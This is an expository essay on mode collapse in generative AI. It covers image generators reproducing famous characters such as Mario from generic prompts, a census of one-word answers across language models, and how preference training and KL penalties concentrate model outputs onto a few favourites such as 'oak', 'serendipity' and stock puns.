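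In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) tested prompts closer to ordinary requests. With Stable Diffusion XL, "a mustachioed character" produced varied figures, most of which had little in common with Mario except the moustache. The pictures grew more like him as the prompt added a red hat, blue overalls and white gloves. "Italian plumber", though just as short as the first prompt, was strongly associated with him. This fits the sparsity prediction, since many characters have moustaches but few famous ones are Italian plumbers.

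They also proposed a way to avoid famous characters. The program generates many pictures in secret and shows the user only the most typical, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to the others:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(y_i,y_j).$$

Here $y_i$ is the picture in question, $n$ is the number of pictures, and $d$ is the distance between two of them. Combined with rewriting and negative prompts, this almost entirely prevented copyrighted characters from appearing when the original prompt didn't name them.

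But choosing the picture with the lowest average distance to the others fails when collapse is severe, because an individual that the generator returns most of the time is also its most typical output. Suppose that two pictures of Mario are 0.1 apart, two of different unknown plumbers are 0.4 apart, and a picture of Mario and one of an unknown plumber are 0.5 apart. If 10 of 100 pictures show Mario, each is on average 0.46 from the other pictures, while each picture of an unknown plumber is 0.41 from the others, so the user gets an unknown plumber. If 55 show Mario, the averages are 0.28 and 0.46, and the user gets Mario.

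### One-word prompts and the Midjourney lawsuits

In some of the best-known examples, AI researcher Gary Marcus and film artist Reid Southen got recognisable characters from the image generator Midjourney without naming the characters or their films (*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, 2024). The one-word prompt "screencap" produced pictures that closely resembled film frames. On DALL·E 3, "animated toys" returned a range of familiar characters. Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* reports similar results from other generators with the prompts "animated toys" and "outer space bounty hunter".

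These prompts do ask for a kind of thing, and a much broader kind than "videogame, plumber". The results show that a generator can return stored characters even when a huge number of other pictures would fit. But the generator returned a range of toys from different films rather than one individual, and Marcus and Southen weren't trying to measure how often such results occur.

One example suggests that looking for familiar faces can miss some cases. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* describes a user who asked for video-game concept art of a plumber exploring pipes full of treasure. Apart from a red cap, the figure didn't look much like Mario. When the user asked for the character to look into the camera, he became a perfect copy of Mario.

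Marcus and Southen thought the cleanest remedy would be to retrain the models without copyrighted material, but that may be harder than it sounds. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader from a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. It also shows a training photograph for each character, possibly of a costume or toy. The prompts named the characters, so the model might still draw an unknown figure if asked for "a superhero".

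Film studios have since used similar examples in court. Disney and Universal (2025) sued Midjourney in California in June. Most of the prompts in their complaint name a character or a film, but "Superhero fight scene" returned Spider-Man and "Pixar" returned Sulley, the blue monster from *Monsters, Inc.* The studios also complained of backgrounds, costumes and accessories that the prompts hadn't mentioned. If these details match particular pictures, they are evidence that the model stored those pictures. Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September. IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney's Copyright Infringement is 'Systematic' and 'Willful'* (2025) quotes "classic comic book superhero battle" as a prompt that returned the company's characters.

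Spider-Man is a reasonable result for the prompt "Superhero fight scene", but the complaint doesn't show whether he appeared in nearly every attempt or in one out of fifty. In July 2026, Midjourney argued that the studios should disclose all the prompts they had tried and all the results, not only those that returned their characters (Sizov, 2026, in the Ukrainian news report *Midjourney*). This would help to establish how often he appeared, but only for the prompts that the studios chose to try.

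Midjourney denies that it regurgitates training material. It compared itself to an artist who learns patterns and techniques from other works in its reply to Disney and Universal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. But a generator that draws a recognizable Spider-Man has memorized the character in the wider sense, even if it never copies a picture of him.

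The court has combined the studios' cases. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the pictures and captions it used to train versions 4 to 8. Their experts could then count how often each character appears, which would let them test the frequency prediction, but independent researchers won't have access. In July, Midjourney also asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a recent Supreme Court ruling about internet providers. The studios opposed the request, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, and the judge had not ruled by mid-October.

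### Is Mario what the user meant?

In 2025 a Hacker News user called MgB2 complained that a prompt for an archaeologist had returned practically a publicity photograph of Indiana Jones. The prompt would have allowed a woman, another period or a different hat. Someone replied that almost anyone playing charades would have guessed Indiana Jones.

The same defence works for Mario, and it goes roughly like this:

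1. Nearly everyone who types "videogame, plumber" has heard of Mario, and few could name another one, except perhaps his brother Luigi.
2. People choose words with some idea of how others will understand them. Someone who wanted an unknown plumber would realise that these words suggest Mario, and would add something to rule him out.
3. So most people who type only these words want Mario.
4. A generator should return whatever the user most probably wants.
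5. So it should return Mario.

The second step leaves out that people who want Mario can just type his name. Suppose that 1,000 people want a picture of Mario and 100 want a new plumber for a game of their own. If 2% of the first group and half of the second type "videogame, plumber", the prompt comes from 20 people who want Mario and 50 who don't, so 29% of the people who type it want him. If the service blocks his name and 30% of the first group type the description instead, the prompt comes from 300 people who want Mario and 50 who don't, so 86% want him. Blocking Mario's name can therefore make him a better guess when someone types the description. No one has published the real numbers, and CopyCat, the website for He and colleagues' project, leaves open whether someone who asks for a "gotham superhero" must want Batman.

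The fourth step is also questionable. A generator that always makes the most probable guess would satisfy 86% of users every time and the other 14% never. The two mistakes also have different consequences. A user who wanted Mario and got a stranger will notice and can add more detail, but one who wanted a stranger and got a character from a game they have never played may publish the picture without realising. Hoag and colleagues note that this is more likely with less famous characters.

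Even if users who ask for a video-game plumber usually want Mario, the generator may return him because of its training captions, which describe existing pictures rather than what anyone wished to see. If most captions about video-game plumbers come with pictures of Mario, he will dominate the output whether users want him or a new character. One way to test this is to change what the user evidently wants while keeping most of the words, and then to change most of the words while keeping what the user wants.

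Sarna and colleagues ran a test close to the first one, using He and colleagues' 50 characters. They asked three generators for a character "transformed into an entirely original creation", with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. Human judges found 85% fewer infringing pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, but only almost 10% fewer from PixArt and about 8% fewer from Stable Diffusion 3. Elsewhere, Sarna and colleagues report no reduction for Stable Diffusion 3, so the effect on that model was small at best. The prompts also still named the character, so a user might have wanted a new version of Mario instead of a new character. Prompts with ten keywords and no name would be a fairer test.

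The large drop for Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't show that the model understood the request for something original either. Another version of the instructions also asked for originality and a legally distinct picture, but left out shapes, colours and clothes. It reduced infringement by only about 40%, based on Sarna and colleagues' figures. They suspect that the concrete words made the difference. A network can follow an instruction like "different colors" without understanding why the user wants them.

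For the reverse test, He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each character's name. A person would usually recognize "Pikachy" as Pikachu, but Playground drew only eight of the 50 characters, down from about 30. With three letters replaced, it drew one. So the model often fails to draw a character the user clearly wants, even though it often draws that character when the user has asked for someone new. One would expect this from a network that matches words to stored figures, not from one that infers what people mean.

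Systems that put a language model in front of the image generator can do better. The DALL·E instructions that He and colleagues used tell the language model to recognise misspelled names, such as "Barake Obema". In a separate test, they gave a language model 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts, and asked whether each resembled a copyrighted character. The model was right about 95% of the time. A service that recognised that a prompt suggested Mario still wouldn't know whether the user wanted him, but it could ask.

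## "Name a tree": one-word answers from 105 language models

One-word answers can be counted, whereas pictures need a judge to decide whether they show Mario, and GPT-4V got about one picture in six wrong. Parikh's census used 96 requests like "Name a tree" and 105 language models released over about five years. Each model received each request eight times, each time in a new conversation, at a temperature of 1 and with an instruction to reply with only one word. A program reduced every reply to a single word, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches.

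| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a mountain | Everest | 96% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a vegetable | carrot | 92% |
| Name a painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. Answers from the 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole group, so small or unusual models weren't responsible.

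The strangest result is "serendipity", which made up 372 of the 816 answers when models could name any English word. The next most common answer, "apple", came up only 44 times. This counts against the sparsity prediction, which is that collapse is worst where few stored members fit. The Sahara and Everest results are consistent with that prediction, since few deserts and mountains are world-famous. But the request for a word was the broadest of all, and its answers were twice as concentrated as those to "Name a virtue".

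### Scoring a model's conformity

Parikh gives each answer $a$ a score called surprisal, which measures how rare it is among the answers of all the other models:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the other models gave to the request, and $V$ is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

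Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", including 797 oaks and 20 maples, and named eight different trees in all. "Oak" then scores $-\log_2(798/840)$, or 0.07 bits. "Maple" scores 5.3 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7. A model that answered "oak" seven times and "maple" once would average 0.73 bits. Each extra bit means a model's answers are about half as likely to come from the rest of the group.

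Over all categories, the averages ran from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. A high score can come from steady but unusual favourites. Claude Fable 5, for example, answered "gouda" for cheese and "mango" for fruit all eight times. It can also come from drawing more widely from the same probabilities. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04, but when Parikh repeated the requests at temperature 0, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model. Its most probable answers were the usual ones, and only the random draw had hidden this. (Nearly half of the services ignored the temperature setting, so this check wasn't possible for every model.)

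Many newer models can reason in writing before they answer, and this made their answers more conventional. Of 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off, 22 had lower scores with it on, and the average fell from 2.10 to 1.54 bits.

### Picasso or Van Gogh

The instruction to use one word might push models towards a few short answers, so Parikh asked again without it and took the first answer each model settled on. Oak still made up 95% of the tree answers. Rose, the most common flower, fell from 93% to 85%. The most common answer did change where the answers were names. When asked to name a painter, the models most often answered Picasso if they had to use one word, and Vincent van Gogh if they didn't.

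In this category the models return a particular person, as image generators do with Mario, and the result shows that a small change in the request can replace one individual with another. Picasso usually goes by a single word, while "Van Gogh" is two. If a model gave Van Gogh a probability of 50% and Picasso 35%, and the instruction halved the weight of longer names, Picasso would lead by 35 to 25 with no change in what the model had learned about painters. Picasso's 59% is therefore partly a result of asking for one word.

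Wording also matters when the answer is a kind of thing. "Name a gemstone" gave one of the most varied results in the census, with diamond at 30% and sapphire at 27%. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead, 88% of the answers were "diamond". Both theories of categories are consistent with this, because under both, members are compared with a description, and the description has changed. A percentage from the census may therefore not hold for a different wording of the request.

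### What people say first

Psychologists have long asked people to list members of categories and published the results as category-production norms. William Battig and William Montague compiled a well-known set in 1969, and James Van Overschelde and colleagues updated it in 2004 using answers from American undergraduates. The norms include how many people gave each answer first, so Parikh could compare people's answers with models' answers in 20 categories.

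The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Oak was the first tree named by 31% of people. The two exceptions were occupations, where people and models were about equally concentrated, and countries, where 66% of the students named their own, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over countries such as Japan, France and Canada. Students' own lives suggest answers to some of these questions, and perhaps they name different trees because their lives differ.

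The comparison is inexact because the students listed as many members of each category as they could, while the models had to give one. A wider sample of people would probably also have given more varied answers. Each student counted once and each model eight times, so Parikh corrected for this by giving each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one person had given, so the models mostly stayed within the range of human answers but used little of it.

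Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, found something similar in word association, where people respond to a word with the first word that comes to mind. They compared answers from about 100 people to each of 490 words with answers from three models, each prompted 100 times per word. For "beach", people gave 30 different responses, and 47% of them said "sand". Mistral 7B gave 17 different responses and Llama 3.1 8B gave four. Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest of the three, said "sand" every time. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single "prototypical" participant.

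Raising the temperature made the responses more varied but less typical of people. A higher temperature flattens the model's existing probabilities, but it doesn't adjust them to match the proportions found in a human population. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports that no single model or combination of models matched the full range of human answers in a task where people say as many words as they can that begin with F.

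### Is oak the most typical tree?

Typicality is the obvious explanation for "oak", "hammer" and "carrot". In a 1975 study, Eleanor Rosch had 209 English speakers rate several hundred items from 1 to 7 on how good an example of its category each one was. They rated a chair as a better example of furniture than a clock.

These ratings predict a good deal of other behaviour. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. They learn typical members of a category sooner and tend to name them more readily when listing its members. They are also more willing to conclude that all birds have a property after hearing that robins have it than after hearing that penguins do.

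Early language models reproduced the ratings poorly. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured the probability that models such as BERT and GPT-2 assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for 565 items from Rosch's study. The correlations with human ratings were between 0.24 and 0.41. A simple program that only counted sequences of up to five words did nearly as well as some of the smaller models.

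Results from newer models depend on how researchers measure typicality. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined the vectors, or lists of numbers, with which more than 40 models represent words internally. Grouping the vectors by similarity roughly reproduced human categories. But in most models, how close an item's vector was to its category's, such as "robin" to "bird", had a correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings. BERT, a much older model, did better than most at 0.38. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that instead asked ChatGPT for ratings, which were comparable to people's, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. A model can evidently judge typicality when asked, even if distances between its word vectors don't show it.

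Neither method tests which member a model produces. Pedrotti and colleagues tested this by asking 365 Italian speakers and several language models to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta. The models' lists agreed poorly with the people's. Even for the best model for this purpose, Llama 3.1 70B, about 18% of the answers never occur in a large collection of Italian text. One was a "red California fir", apparently built on the pattern of real names such as "Douglas fir". The model had combined familiar parts, as Jern and Kemp's students did with their virus genomes. The census was unlikely to produce such inventions, because every model can name at least one real tree.

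Fruit is a good test of whether human typicality explains the models' answers. Of their 828 answers, 83% were "apple" and only three were "orange", although orange is highly typical in Rosch's ratings and 14% of people in the norms named it first. If the models started from people's sense of what is typical and exaggerated it, orange could have become rare, but less typical fruits should have become even rarer, leaving orange in second place. Instead, 77% of the answers other than "apple" were "mango".

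### Do different models give the same answer?

The census combines answers from many models, so its high percentages mean that models from competing companies agree. Whether they also agree in longer texts is disputed.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and had each model answer each prompt 50 times. The researchers used a network to turn each answer into a vector, then measured the similarity between vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Answers to the same prompt from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

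Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison with unrelated prompts. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a length and a style, so they will be similar even if their ideas have nothing in common. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. So did 61% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. Some convergence remains after the correction, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

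Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to, a method that doesn't use vectors. A river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original project, and a weaver in only 3.3%. A river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 other models, most of them newer. They present this as a correction to the original description, which had two main groups. The correction strengthens the case for collapse, because one image dominates and the supposed second group hardly exists.

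Nobody knows how often people would choose a river as a metaphor for time. It is among the oldest such metaphors, so the models may just be copying human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small comparison, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The norms in Parikh's comparison date from 2004, before language models could have written the answers. They support the view that models converge more than people do, though only for single words.

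Models from different companies may agree because they learned from much the same text, or because some learned from other models' output. The census provides weak evidence that a model's family matters. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar pattern of unusual answers was from the same family, such as Llama or Claude. Parikh would have expected about 43 if models in a family shared only a general tendency to give unusual answers. Models in a family usually share both pretraining data and post-training methods, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

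### Is the winner just the most common word?

The frequency prediction is that the individual with the most stored views should win. Parikh tested a simple version by looking up how common each answer is in large collections of text. In only 14 of 96 categories, the winner was also the most common in text of all the words that models had given. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", but it made up four of the 828 vegetables that models named. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

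Within a category, models tended to give more common words more often, with an average correlation of 0.30. But a program that drew from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is would produce the models' top answer only 12% of the time on average, against 63% in the census. Sharpening can't close this gap, because it would favour the most common word, which is usually not the models' top answer.

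An exemplar theorist could object that the count includes texts such as potato recipes, which mention a vegetable without offering it as an example of one. The relevant number might be how often "carrot" follows phrases like "a vegetable such as", which Parikh didn't count. The exemplar formula can also fit the result if carrots are closer to the description than potatoes are. With a sensitivity of 2, carrots would have to be 3.2 units closer to win by 762 answers to four with a third as many views as potatoes. But unless someone measures these distances independently, the formula can fit any winner.

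In a preliminary analysis of metaphors, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) similarly found that frequency in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict which image a model will favour. So the frequency prediction fails for plain word counts, but the version that exemplar theory needs hasn't been properly tested.

### What comes second

Models in the census that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrots.

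This resembles the replacement prediction, that when something blocks the first stored item, the next one appears. But nothing blocked the favourite here. Some models gave another answer, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. A direct test would forbid "oak" and record the same models' answers. The one-word rule for painters is closer to such a test, because it put Van Gogh at a disadvantage and another world-famous painter took his place.

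Even a clean result would barely help decide between the two theories of categories. If a filter removes Mario, an image generator can draw an anonymous plumber who resembles the average of many. But a language model has no word for the average vegetable, so a prototype model would have to name the real vegetable closest to its prototype, or the next closest if that one was forbidden. Both theories therefore predict a shared second choice.

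Asking for something different can move the collapse to another answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when they were asked for any fruit, but three of the 12 made up 84% of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or telling it to avoid what most language models would write, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. These figures exclude answers whose main idea was unclear, and such answers became more common. The number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

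### When the common answer takes over

If the favourites come from pretraining, they should already lead before post-training begins. Parikh put the 96 requests to three models whose developers have published a copy from each stage, and measured how often each copy gave the answer that won the census:

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
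|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers, produced the largest change in every case. Preference training added little here, though it can narrow a model's output considerably in other tasks. The table exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, because a model that has only been pretrained continues documents and often doesn't answer the question.

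To get around this, Parikh read the models' probabilities directly for the leading answers in each category, about six on average. The pretrained models already ranked the census winner first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the larger OLMo model, fine-tuning left this figure at 68% but raised the winner's share of the probability among those candidates from 44% to 58%. So in most categories, fine-tuning strengthened the answer that already ranked first. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) describes a similar effect when models had to give a random number: preference training moved probability onto a few answers that were already prominent, above all 7.

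To test the effect of fine-tuning, Fortier, Chen and West trained the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that avoided both the five test subjects and the expected images. One image was still clearly the most common for four of the five subjects, including time. They then added one example for each subject. When the example used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. The sixth most common image stayed between 1% and 12% when the example used it instead. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still wrote about rivers.

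They also produced collapse without any fine-tuning. When they asked pretrained models to complete a metaphor, the images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put the assistant-like phrase "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%, and Qwen3 did the same in 76%. A pretrained model can evidently give varied or uniform answers depending on the kind of text it seems to be continuing, and fine-tuning makes it always write as an assistant.

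In one of Fortier and colleagues' experiments, an implausible metaphor for time took hold after five to seven copies of it were included in the training examples. Their conclusion from another experiment, that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one, is therefore too strong. Differences between two versions of DeepSeek also suggest that later training can change the favourites. Both versions come from the same pretraining, but their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because there were only eight answers per category and the newer version's answers vary a lot.

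"Serendipity" is the clearest exception to the timing prediction. The pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts at "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these show an assistant using a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often, 21 times. These examples are a plausible source, but nobody has tested this by retraining the model without them. Preference training and reinforcement learning then reduced the word's share to 2%, so OLMo's training doesn't explain how other models came to give it nearly half the time.

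## "Tell me a joke": stock items and training on human preferences

A joke, unlike a one-word answer such as "oak", is long enough to trace to the text a model learned it from. If a model tells a joke in wording that people already use, it has almost certainly memorized the joke.

In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, in ten different wordings and always in a new conversation (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). They got 1,008 jokes, and over 90% were the same 25. Four puns accounted for half of the total: a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field, a tomato that blushes at the salad dressing, a maths book with too many problems, and atoms that make up everything. The wording of the request made no noticeable difference. These figures are historical, since the model ChatGPT used at the time, a version of GPT-3.5,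 is long obsolete.

### Where the jokes came from

A web search found all 25 jokes word for word. ChatGPT had been open to the public for only a few months, so it probably wasn't their source. Jentzsch and Kersting couldn't see the training data, so they couldn't count how often each joke occurred there or find out when the model learned it. They suspected that post-training had taught the model the most frequent ones.

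Some of the rarer jokes are even better evidence of storage, because ChatGPT garbled them. One of the 25 was about a man who put his money in the freezer because he wanted cold hard cash. ChatGPT also told one about a man who put his watch in the blender to make time fly. Twice, it said the man put his money in the blender to make time fly, which makes no sense. It had apparently joined the beginning of one stored joke to the end of another.

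Jentzsch and Kersting wondered beforehand whether OpenAI had given ChatGPT a list of jokes to choose from. They rejected this idea because the counts were so uneven, from 140 for the scarecrow joke to five for the rarest of the 25. The botched jokes are also evidence against a fixed list, since it wouldn't contain them.

Narrower requests produced new but mostly worse jokes. When asked for a joke about cats, ChatGPT explained that a cat had put his paw in the air to catch a snowflake, which has the form of a joke but no pun. Repeated requests for a joke about machine learning each returned a different joke in the same question-and-answer form. These results qualify the sparsity prediction, because a model may return the same joke every time if only one stored joke fits the request, but if none fits, it has to make one up, and its answers can vary.

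Retelling an old joke is a reasonable response to "tell me a joke", and people mostly do the same, as Jentzsch and Kersting point out. The puzzle is why a model that must have been trained on thousands of jokes produced so few different ones.

### Jokes from 2025 models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested ten models, nearly all from 2025, on requests of the form "Write me a joke about an octopus". They took 100 topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes and collected 30 jokes per topic from each model. Their variety score is 100% minus the average similarity between the jokes' vectors, so a score of zero means all the jokes were the same.

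The average score was 30. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 17, GPT-4.1 scored 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30. Asking for five jokes at a time raised the average to 59, so the lower scores indicate a lot of repetition. In the paper's opening illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee replies each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. That joke was number 14 on ChatGPT's list in 2023.

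Two models that reason in writing before they answer scored much higher, OpenAI's o3 at 49 and DeepSeek-R1 at 56. Telling the models to think step by step also raised the average from 30 to 40. Reasoning had the opposite effect in the one-word census. *Verbalized Sampling* hints at the same contrast, since thinking step by step slightly reduced the share of valid answers that the models covered on questions such as "Name a US state", from 10% to 8%. Perhaps drafting several jokes helps a model move past the first one, while thinking about states only gives it more reasons to choose California.

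### How a taste for the familiar becomes a power

Preference training could turn a large store of jokes into a short list. The model earns a reward $r$ for its answer and pays a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

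where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and the model's answers $y$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The expression in square brackets must therefore have the same value for every answer to a given prompt. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula introduced at the start:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

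On its own, this formula doesn't make familiar jokes more dominant if all jokes earn the same reward. Zhang and colleagues add the assumption that raters give higher marks to text that sounds familiar, and they measure familiarity by the probability that the pretrained model gives to the text. The reward then has three parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

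Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. When this reward goes into the optimum, the middle part becomes $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise multiplies every answer by the same amount and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. What remains is

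$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so among them training only raises the original probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which sharpens the distribution.

Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$. The power is then 5, and raising each probability to it gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 92%, 7% and 1%. Even a slight bias among raters can produce this effect, because the power depends on the bias's size relative to $\beta$, which developers often make very small.

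### Measuring the bias

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a pretrained model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. An answer that was one standard deviation more probable had 42 to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating.

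Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Familiar phrasing is often clearer, and a rater who rewards clarity isn't biased, so part of the measured $\alpha$ may belong in $r_{\text{true}}$. The answers in HelpSteer are also mostly ordinary assistant replies, and people may value surprise more in a joke than in those.

The formula also uses the log probability of the whole answer, while the estimate of 0.57 is for the average per token. For a joke of 20 tokens, the equivalent value for the whole answer is only about 0.03. The bias can then cause severe collapse only if the penalty is weak. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power is about 1.3, and the first of the three jokes rises from 50% to just 55%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the power is about 3.9, and that joke's share rises to 86%.

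Language models now often do the rating instead of people, a shift Song describes. They have biases of their own, such as a preference for longer answers and for answers from their own model family, and they may share people's preference for familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in a dataset rated by GPT-4, five pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 58 to 60% of pairs. For summaries rated by people, the figure was 52 to 56%. The datasets contain different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the raters.

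### Collapse without biased raters

Collapse would happen even if raters were perfectly fair. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculated the same optimum at settings that developers commonly use. With $\beta = 0.001$, a joke that scores 0.1 higher than an equally likely one ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. Scores are rarely exactly equal, so a perfectly trained model will return a single joke.

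The two explanations differ on which joke wins. If raters favour the familiar, the winner is the joke that was already most common. If small differences in reward decide, it can be a rare one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers come out equally likely when

$$r_2 - r_1 = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

For the jokes that start at 0.5 and 0.2, the less common one becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by 0.092 when $\beta = 0.1$, or by 0.0009 when $\beta = 0.001$. With a penalty that weak, almost any quirk in the rewards can change which joke is most likely.

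Developers often train models on problems with checkable solutions, where correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The optimum then keeps the original ratios between the probabilities of correct answers, whatever $\beta$ is, so this training never makes a rare correct answer more likely than a common one.

In practice, training can narrow the answers further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the limits of real networks, which can't produce every possible set of probabilities and so may be unable to reach the optimum. When the penalty is weak, a network that is correct slightly more often scores higher on the training objective than one with more varied answers, even if the second is closer to the original model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes the collapse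 to maximising average reward, and argues that it requires neither poor exploration nor a weak penalty.

The problem was known before ChatGPT. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if training maximises reward with no penalty, the best possible model always gives the single highest-scoring text, even if the rewards match human preferences perfectly. People who agree on which joke is best may still not want to hear it every time.

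GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small correction to the rewards. Every answer above a quality threshold gets the reward of the most familiar good answer, plus a bonus for being less familiar. For the three jokes, bonuses of 0, $0.51\beta$ and $0.92\beta$ make all three equally likely. In their experiments, the correction improved the quality and variety of answers from language models and from models that design molecules.

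### Asking for five jokes

Users can try to get more varied answers by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at once. In another version, which they call verbalized sampling, they also asked for a probability for each answer. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, and that a typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. They expected the probabilities to help further, by recovering how common each answer was in pretraining.

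People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

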